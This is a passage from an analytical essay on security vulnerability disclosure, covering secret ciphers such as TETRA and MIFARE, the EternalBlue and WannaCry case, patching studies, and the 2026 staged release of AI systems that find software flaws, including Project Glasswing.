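The customers had even less chance of learning the truth about TETRA, a radio standard that police forces, railways, ports and power companies use. The European standards body ETSI introduced the standard in 1995 and kept its encryption algorithms secret. Equipment makers could see them only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

In 2023 researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue announced that they had extracted secret encryption algorithms from a radio. TEA1, the cipher sold for commercial and infrastructure use, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, so an eavesdropper had to try about four billion keys instead of a trillion trillion. An ordinary computer could do that in minutes. TEA2, the version reserved for European police and emergency services, did not have this weakness. Because the specification was secret, a power company could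 not have discovered the difference by reading it.

ETSI rejected the word "backdoor", replying that export controls had determined the cipher's strength when the standard was written and that it knew of no attacks on working networks. Export controls may explain the short key, but they don't explain why buyers should have believed they had 80 bits. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none happened, since someone who listens to a radio signal and decrypts it at home leaves no trace on the network.

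For 28 years, anyone with inside knowledge or the skill to take a radio apart could discover the short key, while users went on discussing their work over the air. When users found out, they couldn't fix TEA1 with a patch. They had to either switch to another cipher, which could mean buying new radios, or add another layer of encryption. Secrecy had kept them from learning about the problem before they bought the equipment, when the knowledge would have been most useful.

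Later in 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish all the algorithms that protect TETRA's radio link. But other bodies still kept secret the extra layer of encryption that ETSI had recommended to TEA1 users. Midnight Blue examined this layer in 2025 and found that the version it extracted from one maker's radio reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. ETSI said that the layer was not part of its standard. Users who had followed ETSI's advice and paid for the extra layer could not check its strength and might again have bought weaker protection than advertised.

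### Two courts

Makers of secret ciphers have twice asked a court to prevent publication, with opposite results. The first case concerned MIFARE Classic, a chip used in London and Dutch travel cards and in many office passes. Its maker, NXP, relied on a secret cipher with a 48-bit key. In 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the cipher and showed how to copy cards. They told NXP and the Dutch government in March and planned to publish in October.

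NXP argued that its customers could not replace their cards and readers in time. In July a court in Arnhem refused to block the paper's publication, relying on the researchers' freedom of expression. It reasoned that any damage would come from the sale of a defective chip, not from an article describing the defects.

Large customers then moved to stronger cards, much as advocates of publication would predict. London and the Netherlands did so over the next few years, although Dutch journalists showed in 2011 that people could still add credit to the old cards with cheap equipment and free software. The transport companies bore most of that cost, and passengers very little. Building owners were slower to change. Some of the Saflok hotel locks that researchers opened in 2024 still used MIFARE Classic cards, sixteen years after the Dutch ruling. Guests in those hotels had gained nothing from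 publication and had no reason to know what chip was in their key.

In the other case, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, who had both worked on the MIFARE research, joined Baris Ege to study Megamos Crypto, the secret cipher in the immobilisers of Volkswagens and many other cars. They told the chip's maker about their results in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present them at a conference. Volkswagen sued, and in June 2013 the High Court in London granted an interim injunction. The judge accepted that academic free speech mattered but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The paper appeared in 2015, with one sentence removed.

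The cipher was not a complete secret even in 2013. The researchers had obtained it by studying the software of a Bulgarian device for programming car keys, which had been on sale since 2009. Anyone with the device and enough skill could have done the same. Although some criminals probably had that skill, most car thieves probably didn't, and the judge had good reason to think a paper with full details would help them.

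The owners were in a similar position under either ruling. Volkswagen could not fix the weak cipher with a software update because it was built into chips in the key and the car. Owners could buy a steering-wheel lock, and a newspaper headline was enough to tell them they might need one. The lawsuit produced those headlines, so it warned owners while withholding the instructions for the attack. Volkswagen presumably did not intend to warn them, and could have done so just as easily without going to court.

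The Dutch ruling depended on institutions that could act on what they read, and many did. Car owners could do much less with the technical details, so the English ruling harmed them less than it might appear. But the injunction also protected a manufacturer from embarrassment for two years, and if Schneier is right about why companies fix flaws, buyers of later cars may have been less well protected as a result.

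### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue, an exploit for the way Windows computers share files, for more than five years without telling Microsoft, according to The Washington Post. The Shadow Brokers announced in August 2016 that they had obtained tools from the agency. The NSA then warned Microsoft, the newspaper reported, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. WannaCry, which could use it to spread between computers without anyone opening a file, appeared on 12 May.

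That was 59 days after the patch. The clinic in the printer example that takes 60 days would have been one day late.

The National Audit Office, which examines British public spending, found that WannaCry disrupted about a third of the 236 health service trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, and infected 595 general practices. The health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and in five areas some patients had to travel further for emergency care. All the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most had Windows 7, for which the March patch was available.

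NHS Digital, the health service's national IT body, had also sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. In Swire's terms, the health service could reach its own side but had no chain of command.

Critics of the NSA's secrecy argue that if the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw around 2012, even slow organisations would have had five years to install the patch instead of 59 days. Windows XP was still receiving free updates then, and many of the machines in use by 2017 would have come with the patch already installed. Herr and Schneier (2017) argue more generally in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that criminals can use the flaws a government keeps for spying if nobody patches them.

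The NSA's supporters can answer that a patch existed before the WannaCry worm, and that hospitals which ignored two alerts in 2017 might also have ignored a bulletin in 2012. There is no public evidence that criminals used EternalBlue during the five years the agency kept it secret. An earlier patch would have revealed the flaw to attackers, as Microsoft's 2008 patch did to Conficker's creators, and organisations that never patch would have faced a worm sooner.

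The critics have the better case where organisations patch slowly, though not where they never patch at all. Hospitals and general practices do eventually replace their computers, so five extra years would probably have protected many of them. But this argument supports telling Microsoft early much more than it supports publishing the exploit. The Shadow Brokers did publish it, which caused the kind of harm Culp and Ranum had warned about.

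The case also exposes a gap in the rediscovery studies. At RAND's rate, somebody had a 26 per cent chance of finding the flaw independently within five years. The criminals behind WannaCry didn't need to find it, because somebody had stolen the NSA's tools and published them. Herr and colleagues note that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had previously come to light through attacks by someone else. They warn against treating this as a rate of 20 per cent, since nobody outside the agency knows how many other flaws it held. Still, the other four came to light through the leak rather than through independent research. A realistic K has to include theft, and one theft can release a whole stock of methods at once.

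### The secrets that held

All these cases are a biased sample, because a secret has to fail before anyone can write about it. If a lock maker discovered a weakness in 1990, told nobody and quietly changed the design, there would be no lawsuit or audit to study, and perhaps no burglary. Cases like TETRA and EternalBlue can show who suffers when secrecy fails, but not how often it fails.

RAND's stock of flaws is valuable because it includes ones that stayed secret. When the data ended in March 2016, more than half were still publicly unknown, some after many years. Even some of these may not have been secret from everyone, since another government or a criminal group could have known about any of them.

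The benefits of publication can be just as hard to see. If a head teacher read about Blaze's method in 2003 and moved the exam papers to another cupboard, there would be no record of any theft this prevented.

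## Can defenders with few resources use what is published?

A head teacher who reads about master keys can move the exam papers the same day, but publishing a software flaw usually protects a small organisation only after several other people have acted. The maker has to write a patch. If the flaw is in a component, every company that builds the component into its own product has to adopt the patch. Someone at the organisation must then hear about it and install it, or apply a workaround, a change of settings that closes the hole without a patch. Publication may speed up some of these steps without affecting the others.

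### Makers under a deadline

Schneier's claim that makers act only under threat of publicity is hard to test, because the flaws that become public aren't a random sample. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested it on flaws from 2001 to 2003 in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, and concluded that disclosure leads makers to release patches sooner.

Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blogger's reanalysis of data on patching times, shows why it is difficult to tell whether disclosure speeds up repairs. In the raw figures, makers took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. The blogger thinks this is because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers repair those first. After allowing for severity and other differences, he calculated that privately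 reported flaws took 35 per cent longer to patch than publicly disclosed ones, and a later version of his model raised this to 63 per cent.

Neither figure is reliable. The blogger calls the first model's quality "very poor", and he may have misread the direction of its effects. This type of model estimates the rate at which patches arrive, so a positive coefficient normally means a faster patch. The coefficient for severe flaws is positive, which fits this reading if makers repair severe flaws first. His average effect for private reports is also positive, which would mean that private reports lead to faster patches, the opposite of his conclusion.

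Project Zero's experience is more informative about deadlines. Before the team existed, its researchers had reported flaws to makers for more than a decade without setting deadlines. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then introduced its 90-day limit. In 2015 it added the 14-day extension, after makers pointed out that a scheduled monthly update might come two days after the deadline. In 2021 it added the 30 days for users to install the patch.

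Google Project Zero (2019), in a policy page it has since updated, counts 2,131 flaws reported under its 90-day limit up to July 2025. Makers fixed 95.5 per cent of them in time, and Project Zero published the other 95 without a patch. Since a 14-day extension became available, 13 per cent of patches have arrived during it, which suggests that some makers work to the deadline. One company became 40 per cent faster at fixing flaws over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

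There is no comparison group, and makers may have become faster for other reasons. Project Zero also understands that some makers prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Part of the improvement may therefore come from makers handling its reports first, which doesn't help a clinic whose printer flaw was reported by a less famous researcher. Brother and Rapid7 needed thirteen months to coordinate the disclosure of flaws in Brother's printers.

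Project Zero argues that publishing the occasional unpatched flaw hardly helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could probably have found another way in. This argument is more convincing for phones and browsers than for printers, since Brother's password procedure was a complete attack on its own. Project Zero accepts that some attackers wait for published flaws that need little further work. The GPT-4 experiment suggests that AI has also reduced the skill needed to complete an attack.

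The harm is easier to see when someone publishes a working exploit. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that when an exploit came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier, and organisations did not fix their systems any sooner. Some of that difference may arise because attackers are more interested in the kind of flaw that people write exploits for. Even so, the result suggests that the clinic gains most when makers believe the threat of publication and researchers seldom have to carry it out.

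### Between the maker and the clinic

After a chip maker fixes a flaw in its driver, phones with that chip stay vulnerable until their manufacturers include the fix in an update. Tim Willis, who heads Project Zero, calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and says it adds significantly to the time users remain exposed.

In July 2025 his team, Project Zero, began a trial meant to shorten it. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now announces which company or project received the report, which product is affected, when it sent the report and when the 90 days end. It still holds back the technical details.

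Suppose the flaw is in a component of the clinic's scanner. The scanner's manufacturer can see in the first week that a repair is probably coming, ask the component's maker about it and set aside time for testing. The clinic can't do anything with the announcement, and probably doesn't know which components its scanner contains. If the trial works, the clinic will notice only that an update arrives sooner.

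Project Zero could instead send the full report privately to companies that depend on the component. It normally refuses requests to do this, because it has seen private sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A public notice contains much less detail, but it gives small scanner manufacturers the same information as large ones.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that an alert with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A reader replied that half the flaws listed under the new policy were in Google's own products.

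Willis expects little panic when a notice names a flawed product, because people now accept that all complex software has flaws. For the same reason, he thinks attackers learn almost nothing from the product's name. That is harder to believe now that language models are good at finding flaws, since an attacker can use one to search the named product.

### 891 servers and a worm

After the maker and its suppliers have provided a patch, someone still has to install it. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) measured how many people did so after one widely publicised flaw. On 30 July 2002 the developers of OpenSSL announced a bug that let an attacker take over a web server, and they released patches the same morning. Rescorla, who had heard about the flaw privately beforehand, listed 891 servers that used the software. Twice a day he sent each one a message that was one byte too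 long. Patched servers rejected the message, while unpatched ones accepted it without damage.

After a week, 23 per cent of the servers were safe. Over the first four weeks, the percentage still vulnerable after t days roughly followed the curve

60 + 36e^(−0.11t).

Among those who acted on the announcement, the number yet to do so halved about every six days, so nearly all had acted within three weeks. Almost 60 per cent of the servers were still vulnerable on 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, when a server owner reported the Slapper worm, which used the flaw to spread.

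News of the worm prompted a second round of repairs, which Rescorla projected would leave about a third of the servers vulnerable. He concluded that administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: those who act when they hear of a flaw, those who act when they hear of an attack, and those who don't act at all. He had expected these administrators to be better than average, since they had chosen to run security software and the main suppliers of their operating systems had updates ready within two days.

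Rescorla thought that most of the people who patched only after the worm appeared had probably heard about the flaw earlier and decided to wait, since news of both travelled through the same channels. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) explains that waiting can be reasonable because it reduces the risk of installing a faulty patch, though it increases the risk of an attack. OpenSSL's first repair contained a mistake that let attackers crash the server. A corrected version followed within ten days, but fewer than 5 per cent of the servers had it after four weeks. A clinic with nobody to undo a bad update has more reason to hesitate than a bank.

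Administrators could also protect their servers without risking a faulty patch. The flaw affected only an obsolete version of the encryption protocol, which they could turn off by changing one line in a settings file and restarting the server. At most ten of the 891 servers showed any sign that someone had done this. Rescorla's best guess was that administrators didn't know they could. The original announcement mentioned that only servers supporting the old protocol were at risk, but more than 90 per cent of the suppliers' notices left this out.

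The problem was a lack of information, and it was easy to correct. The Brother printers' password is a similar case. A receptionist might change it after reading a notice worded "change the password on your printer, and here is how", but won't after reading "authentication bypass in multiple devices".

Rescorla also grouped the servers by operator, using the registration records of their internet addresses.

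| Servers in the study with the same operator | Number of servers | Still vulnerable after 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 673 | 71% |
| 5 to 15 | 46 | 50% |
| 15 to 30 | 69 | 33% |
| 30 to 100 (all at Verio, a hosting company) | 69 | 15% |

The registration records don't always show who runs a server, and small operators aren't always poor. The unpatched servers included some at universities and government agencies. But the difference between 71 and 15 per cent is large, and most of it probably comes from who did the patching. Verio repaired dozens of its customers' servers in about a day, and those customers didn't need to know what OpenSSL was.

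Another hosting company, Alabanza, repaired none of its servers in the first four weeks and all of them once the worm appeared. Neither its customers nor Verio's had a say in when the servers were repaired. Rescorla advised people to ask a hosting company how quickly it patches and to insist on a guarantee, but a small customer has little bargaining power.

He also argued that full details should come out within a month of the announcement or not at all, since nearly everybody who was going to patch did so within three weeks. Project Zero's 30 days fit that advice, but the advice is based on one flaw in 2002. Verizon's more recent median of 43 days for a complete repair suggests that many organisations would now benefit from a longer gap.

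### Forty-three water utilities

Many people who work with small organisations think that more information won't help those organisations much, and that they need somebody to sit down with them. The evidence cited most often comes from American water utilities. Cleaveland (2026) writes in *Project Kaleidoscope* that a utility with a human coach was three times more likely to complete a security programme than one working alone.

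The figure comes from a trial run by the Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit, with money from Microsoft. The institute offered utilities a free course on passwords, software updates, fraudulent emails and safe file storage. One employee at each utility took the course, wrote a plan for dealing with an attack and trained the rest of the staff. Most of these employees also met regularly with a coach. Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, the final report, says that 76.7 per cent of utilities with a coach finished, compared with 23.3 per cent of those without.

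The report's completion rates don't match its own counts. Of the 72 utilities that began, 12 chose to work without a coach, which leaves 60 with one. If 76.7 per cent of those 60 had finished, there would have been 46 coached finishers, but according to the report only 43 utilities finished in total.

The two percentages add up to 100 and match 33 and 10 out of 43, so they look like shares of the utilities that finished, which somebody mistook for completion rates. If so, the uncoached utilities did better, with 10 of 12 finishing (83 per cent) compared with 33 of the 60 coached ones (55 per cent). The report may have counted utilities in some other way, but the claim that coaching triples the completion rate should not be used until somebody explains how.

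The claim has also been exaggerated in retelling. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Beyond the Tap* puts completion with a coach at "over 300% higher", but even the published percentages would make it about 230 per cent higher.

Utilities chose whether to have a coach, and those that declined may have been the most confident. There were also only 12 of them, so an 83 per cent completion rate among them wouldn't prove that coaching does harm. In the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Resiliency for Water Utilities Pilot Interim Report*, 72 per cent of participants finished a pilot with coaches, compared with 11 and 41 per cent in two pilots without. The participants in those pilots may have differed in ways that matter as much as the coaching. One participant said she finished only because she felt accountable to her coach, which is believable but is one person's account.

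Finishing the course is also some way from being secure. Nobody measured whether the utilities that finished suffered fewer break-ins or installed patches sooner.

The trial's evidence is better on what stopped people. Of the 57 who answered the final survey, more than 90 per cent said they understood the basics better. Asked what might still prevent them from acting, 26 mentioned a lack of security staff, 24 a lack of money and 13 a lack of guidance on how to carry out the advice. Some respondents were their utility's only employee. The course was supposed to take an hour a week for six weeks, but most people took much longer to finish because they couldn't spare the hour.

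These answers fit Nather's account of organizations below the security poverty line. People learned from the course, but many then lacked the time and money to act on what they had learned. The survey probably understates the problem, since utilities that dropped out were presumably busier than those that stayed. One person who left during the first phase described a team "swamped with day-to-day operations".

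How utilities heard about the course also made a difference. The institute telephoned more than 1,100 utilities, and only a handful started. More than half of the utilities recruited through a water-industry association finished, compared with a third of those recruited in other ways. The clinic might likewise be more likely to act on a warning about a printer if it came from a professional body it already trusts than from a security company it has never heard of.

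Small details of presentation also mattered. In the first phase, several people stopped 84 per cent of the way through the course. The institute found that the final module began at that point with a lesson headed "Congratulations", and decided to move the lesson to the end.

### Volunteers, shared services and automatic updates

Cleaveland gives another reason for hands-on help besides the coaching figure. She argues that giving a food bank or a volunteer fire department free software won't get it to install updates promptly, because it has nobody to run the software. She wants more money for groups that already send people, including university clinics where students advise local organisations, and state volunteer corps in Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio. She says these and similar groups have deployed thousands of volunteers.

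A volunteer can help a clinic in ways that an advisory can't, such as by finding the printer's settings page, telephoning the contractor who holds the administrator account, or noticing that the scanner is connected to the internet unnecessarily. But new flaws will need patching after the volunteer leaves, and shared services are better suited to this ongoing work. Several states, including Arizona, Texas and Oregon, have regional centres that provide free, continuing security support to public bodies and other local organisations. Microsoft suggests adding security to the work of "circuit riders", technicians who already travel between rural water systems to help with other problems.

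The United States has about 156,000 public water systems, more than 97 per cent of which serve fewer than 10,000 people. The coaching trial got only 43 utilities through its course in about two years, and roughly a third of the utilities that took part were large. Microsoft, which sponsored the trial and has an interest in its success, concedes that demand exceeded the utilities' capacity to take part.

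People who help these defenders also need published information. Rescorla could test 891 servers remotely because OpenSSL's code and patches were public, which let him work out a harmless message that would reveal an unpatched machine. A volunteer group could test every clinic in a county the same way and telephone those still exposed, but not if only the software's maker knew the details of the flaw. Slapper's author used the same public information, and the worm also checked which software a server was running before it attacked.

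Automatic updates reach far more people than volunteers can, because the owner doesn't have to hear about the flaw, understand it or find an hour to deal with it. The hosting companies in Rescorla's study show how much that can matter. Automatic updates also make the dispute over disclosure less important for the clinic, as Ranum expected.

Automatic updates also carry risks for defenders with few resources. A faulty update can stop a clinic's booking system when nobody is there to reverse it. Owners also have to trust the maker to keep sending updates, and makers eventually stop. Companies that sell equipment such as scanners may not allow automatic updates until they have tested them, which leaves the owner waiting on the supplier again.

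Even a clinic whose computers update themselves may benefit from publication, because it puts pressure on makers to write the patches that those updates install. Published advice helps the clinic much less, unless the advice is simple and somebody has time to follow it, as with the printer password.

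## Who is protected when an AI system that finds software flaws goes to selected defenders first?

A clinic that leaves repairs to its suppliers is safer if the suppliers find flaws in their software before attackers do. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to give some suppliers a head start by letting only a limited group of organisations use an AI system that was unusually good at finding flaws. Anthropic was withholding a tool that could find thousands of flaws, rather than the details of one. The clinic benefits only if attackers don't get a similar tool too soon and the repairs reach its machines.

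### One search, two uses

The system, Claude Mythos Preview, is a general-purpose language model that Anthropic did not train specifically for security work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes a process in which a user gives the model a program and a short instruction. The model then reads the code, proposes places where the program might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

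An exploit helps defenders by proving that a flaw is real. Many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless, and a busy maintainer wants proof before spending a week on a repair. But attackers can use the same exploit, and the search for flaws is the same whether the user wants to repair the program or break into it. *SoK* divides the work into finding a flaw, proving it, writing a patch and checking the patch, and treats only patch-writing as mainly defensive.

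If attackers and defenders receive the same tool on the same day, the attackers will usually finish first, because they only need a working exploit, while defenders have to write a patch, test it and get it onto other people's machines. This is especially likely when the target is a clinic that patches late.

The clinic also loses a protection it probably didn't know it had. Sistany, drawing on an argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, points out that experts used to spend their time on the flaws that fetched the highest prices. Most other software was safe only because it wasn't worth their time. When searching is cheap, it can cover the software in an obscure medical scanner as well as Windows, and that protection disappears.

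### A private channel for software makers

Anthropic announced its scheme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. It listed twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software would get access. Partners could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. According to Mosk, Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and also offered to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

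IBM joined Project Glasswing in May. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join and that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The new members were in more than 15 countries, but Anthropic did not name them, so outsiders can't tell how many make the kind of software a clinic uses. In October, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Glasswing's members move to the level called Specialized Access. Organisations can now apply to the program instead of waiting for an invitation, but they still need a security team to do so.

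OpenAI has restricted its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

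These schemes are private channels, like the one Levy criticised in 2001, which sold advance warnings to anyone with $2,500. But most of Glasswing's launch partners make or maintain software that other people use. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a clinic that uses Windows can install the repair too. JPMorganChase is the exception, since a bank that finds a flaw in its own systems mainly protects itself and its customers. The more a scheme favours software makers over large users, the more likely its benefits are to spread.

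### Thirteen firms with the model

Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, has made the most thorough attempt to measure what the partners did with their head start. His working paper, dated November 2026, uses the public catalogue of software flaws to compare the twelve launch partners and IBM with firms that did not have the model, over the six months before the launch and the six months after.

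His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic had barred companies controlled from China since September 2025, so none of them could join. He also compares against 26 large firms from outside China, including security companies, chip makers and banks. Some of these may have joined in June, so he ends that comparison in May.

| Change at partner firms | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 other large firms |
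|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | +120% | +40% |
| Share that attackers exploited within one month | −0.9 points, from 1.4% | −0.6 points, from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Share that attackers exploited within three months | −0.8 points, from 1.7% (not significant) | −1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Share that attackers were already exploiting at publication | −0.8 points, from 1.2% | −0.9 points, from 1.4% |

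Before the launch, each partner published an average of 29 flaws a month. After it, that number rose by about 36 a month relative to the Chinese firms. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and flaws that an outsider can exploit over a network without logging in roughly doubled. Worms need this second kind of flaw, so these flaws matter a great deal to small organisations that attackers wouldn't bother to target individually.

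The partners also don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a catalogue number for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

But the figure of 120 per cent probably overstates the effect of Mythos itself. Chinese firms could not use any of the leading American models, and Anthropic and OpenAI released new public models in the same month as Glasswing. The 26 other large firms could use those public models, so they are a fairer comparison for this purpose. Compared with them, the rise was only about 40 per cent. That estimate is less certain, and it covers only the first two months, when the partners were still getting started.

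Another reason for caution is that early access to Mythos explains only part of the rise in published flaws. Before getting the model, the average partner published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards it published 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped. But this increase accounts for only a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a more generous count. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos, roughly tripled, so some of the improvement in the partners' software came from people using tools that anyone could buy.

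Anthropic also chose the partners, which are some of the largest and best-staffed software makers in the world. A small company that makes dental software might find just as many flaws with the model but lack the engineers to repair them.

### Finding more than anyone can repair

The partners kept up with repairs to the flaws that reached the public catalogue. Mosk found that they repaired flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) no more slowly than before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent.

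This covers only flaws that somebody has repaired and disclosed. The 13 firms together published about 470 additional flaws a month, while the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by late May, most of which were still secret. Mosk suggests that the shortage may now be in the capacity to repair flaws rather than to find them.

Unpublished findings are dangerous if stolen. Sistany argues that a company's list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws is worth more to an attacker than its source code, because somebody has already done the searching. Glasswing has encouraged many organisations to build such lists, and the theft of the NSA's tools showed what can happen when one organisation loses such a collection.

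Flaws in open-source software are more likely to stay unrepaired. *SoK* collected repair figures for large batches of reports sent to outside maintainers. By November 2026, maintainers had repaired 464 of 1,871 flaws that Anthropic reported after a security firm had reviewed them, and only 165 of 3,216 that it sent directly. Project Zero's smaller, more carefully chosen batches had a repair rate of 93 per cent. The programmes reported different kinds of flaws, and many of Anthropic's reports may have been recent, so the gap is partly an artefact. Still, three vendors that searched their own code shipped many times more repairs than before. The tool seems to help most when the organisation that runs it can also repair what it finds.

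This affects the clinic through the components in its scanner. If one of them is an open-source library that two volunteers maintain, a model may find a serious flaw in it within an afternoon. The flaw then stays unfixed until the volunteers get to the report, and whoever runs a similar search next may find it too.

### The same number of attacks

Mosk found no sign of the surge in attacks that critics of disclosure would expect when many flaws are published. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, from 1.4 per cent.

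The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall without any drop in attacks. If a firm publishes 100 flaws one year and 200 the next, and attackers exploit two each year, the share halves but customers are no safer. Something like this seems to have happened with the partners, who published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The additional flaws were mostly ones that nobody was attacking, and Mosk accepts that this alone could produce the lower percentage.

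He calls the fall "suggestive rather than established". The one-month fall is statistically significant only in the comparison with the Chinese firms, and the three-month fall only in the comparison with the other large firms. There are also few cases. In the main comparison, attackers exploited eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months. His counts can rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

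It may also be too early to see the benefit. Most of the exploits that attackers used between April and September probably predate the launch. If the partners are removing flaws that attackers would otherwise find in 2027, the number of attacks should fall later.

One of Mosk's results is less reassuring for owners who never patch. The share of the partners' flaws with public exploit code did not fall relative to that of the other large firms, so the number of flaws with such code rose by about two thirds. This gives low-skill attackers more ready-made methods. They haven't visibly used them yet, but Mosk follows each flaw for at most three months, and attackers have kept using some old flaws for years.

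### Where the outside researchers went

Some researchers earn bug bounties, which companies pay for valid reports of flaws. When the partners began to search their own code with Mythos, these researchers had to compete with a strong new tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who had been publicly credited for a flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China.

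Mosk thinks everybody else benefited, because skilled people moved to software that the model had not reached. If some of them turned to printers and scanners, the clinic might benefit even though the scheme excluded its suppliers.

The shift is small, however. Even researchers who specialised in the partners' code had each found only about one flaw a year there, so a 57 per cent fall means roughly one fewer every two years. If all 981 of these specialists increased their work elsewhere by Mosk's estimate, they would report about 340 more flaws a year, spread over thousands of vendors. By contrast, *SoK* counts nearly 90,000 new flaws in the public catalogue in the first ten months of 2026. Some of the shift may have begun before Glasswing, because these researchers' reports on the partners' code were already declining in 2025.

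Outsiders as a whole sent the partners three times as many reports, and most of the increase came from people who had received no credit in 2024. *SoK* found the same influx across the whole catalogue, where first-time finders received 70 per cent of the credits in 2026. Many newcomers evidently didn't need a place in Glasswing to find flaws.

### How long the head start lasts

Withholding a tool works only until attackers can get another like it. The most likely source is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The developer cannot take back a downloaded copy or monitor how people use it.

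In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a range of four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert difficulty. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as Anthropic's best model from February. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as an Anthropic model from November 2025.

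Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models were catching up. They were also cheaper. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and the comparable Anthropic model both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task and the Anthropic model about $15. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has fewer network tests, and its simulated networks had nobody defending them. It also warned that the estimate could not show whether open-weight models would match Mythos's unusually large advance.

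Within weeks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. On 14 August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3, its next model, so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. In a comparison by Anthropic that *SoK* cites, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14 per cent. That is only one type of test, and other evaluations put GLM-5.3 further behind. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

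If Z.ai kept to its two weeks, a downloadable rival appeared a little over 140 days after Glasswing's launch. That was about long enough for one repair at ordinary speed, if a partner found the flaw on the first day and reported it to another company. *SoK* gives a median of roughly 96 to 119 days for vendors to repair flaws that ZDI reports, and Verizon's median for a complete repair was 43 days. Adding the two gives a rough estimate of 139 to 162 days. The clinic that takes 60 days to patch would have been too late, and an organisation that joined in June had fewer than 90 days to begin with.

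Companies that repair their own software can be much quicker. Google's Chrome team took a median of 16 to 26 days to repair flaws that outsiders credited to an AI system, and Chrome normally updates itself. The head start was probably long enough for a clinic's browser but probably too short for its scanner, even if the scanner's maker had been a partner.

### Fixes and rumours

Attackers can also use such a model to turn published fixes into exploits. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before users receive the update containing it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

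The bank and the clinic are equally exposed during this gap because no update exists yet. The clinic then stays exposed for longer. A thousand dollars is also a modest price for a method that might work on every unpatched copy of a popular browser, and the buyer doesn't need the skill to develop it alone. The case for secrecy depends on the distinction between skilled and low-skill attackers, which starts to matter less than whether an attacker can spend $1,000.

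Glasswing makes this more pressing because partners that find more flaws publish more repairs. It also strengthens the case for developers to keep repairs private briefly, until the update is ready to install. Firefox is only one example, and a demonstration by researchers doesn't show that criminals are widely attacking this way. *SoK* found that the time between disclosure and recorded attacks had not noticeably shortened by late 2026.

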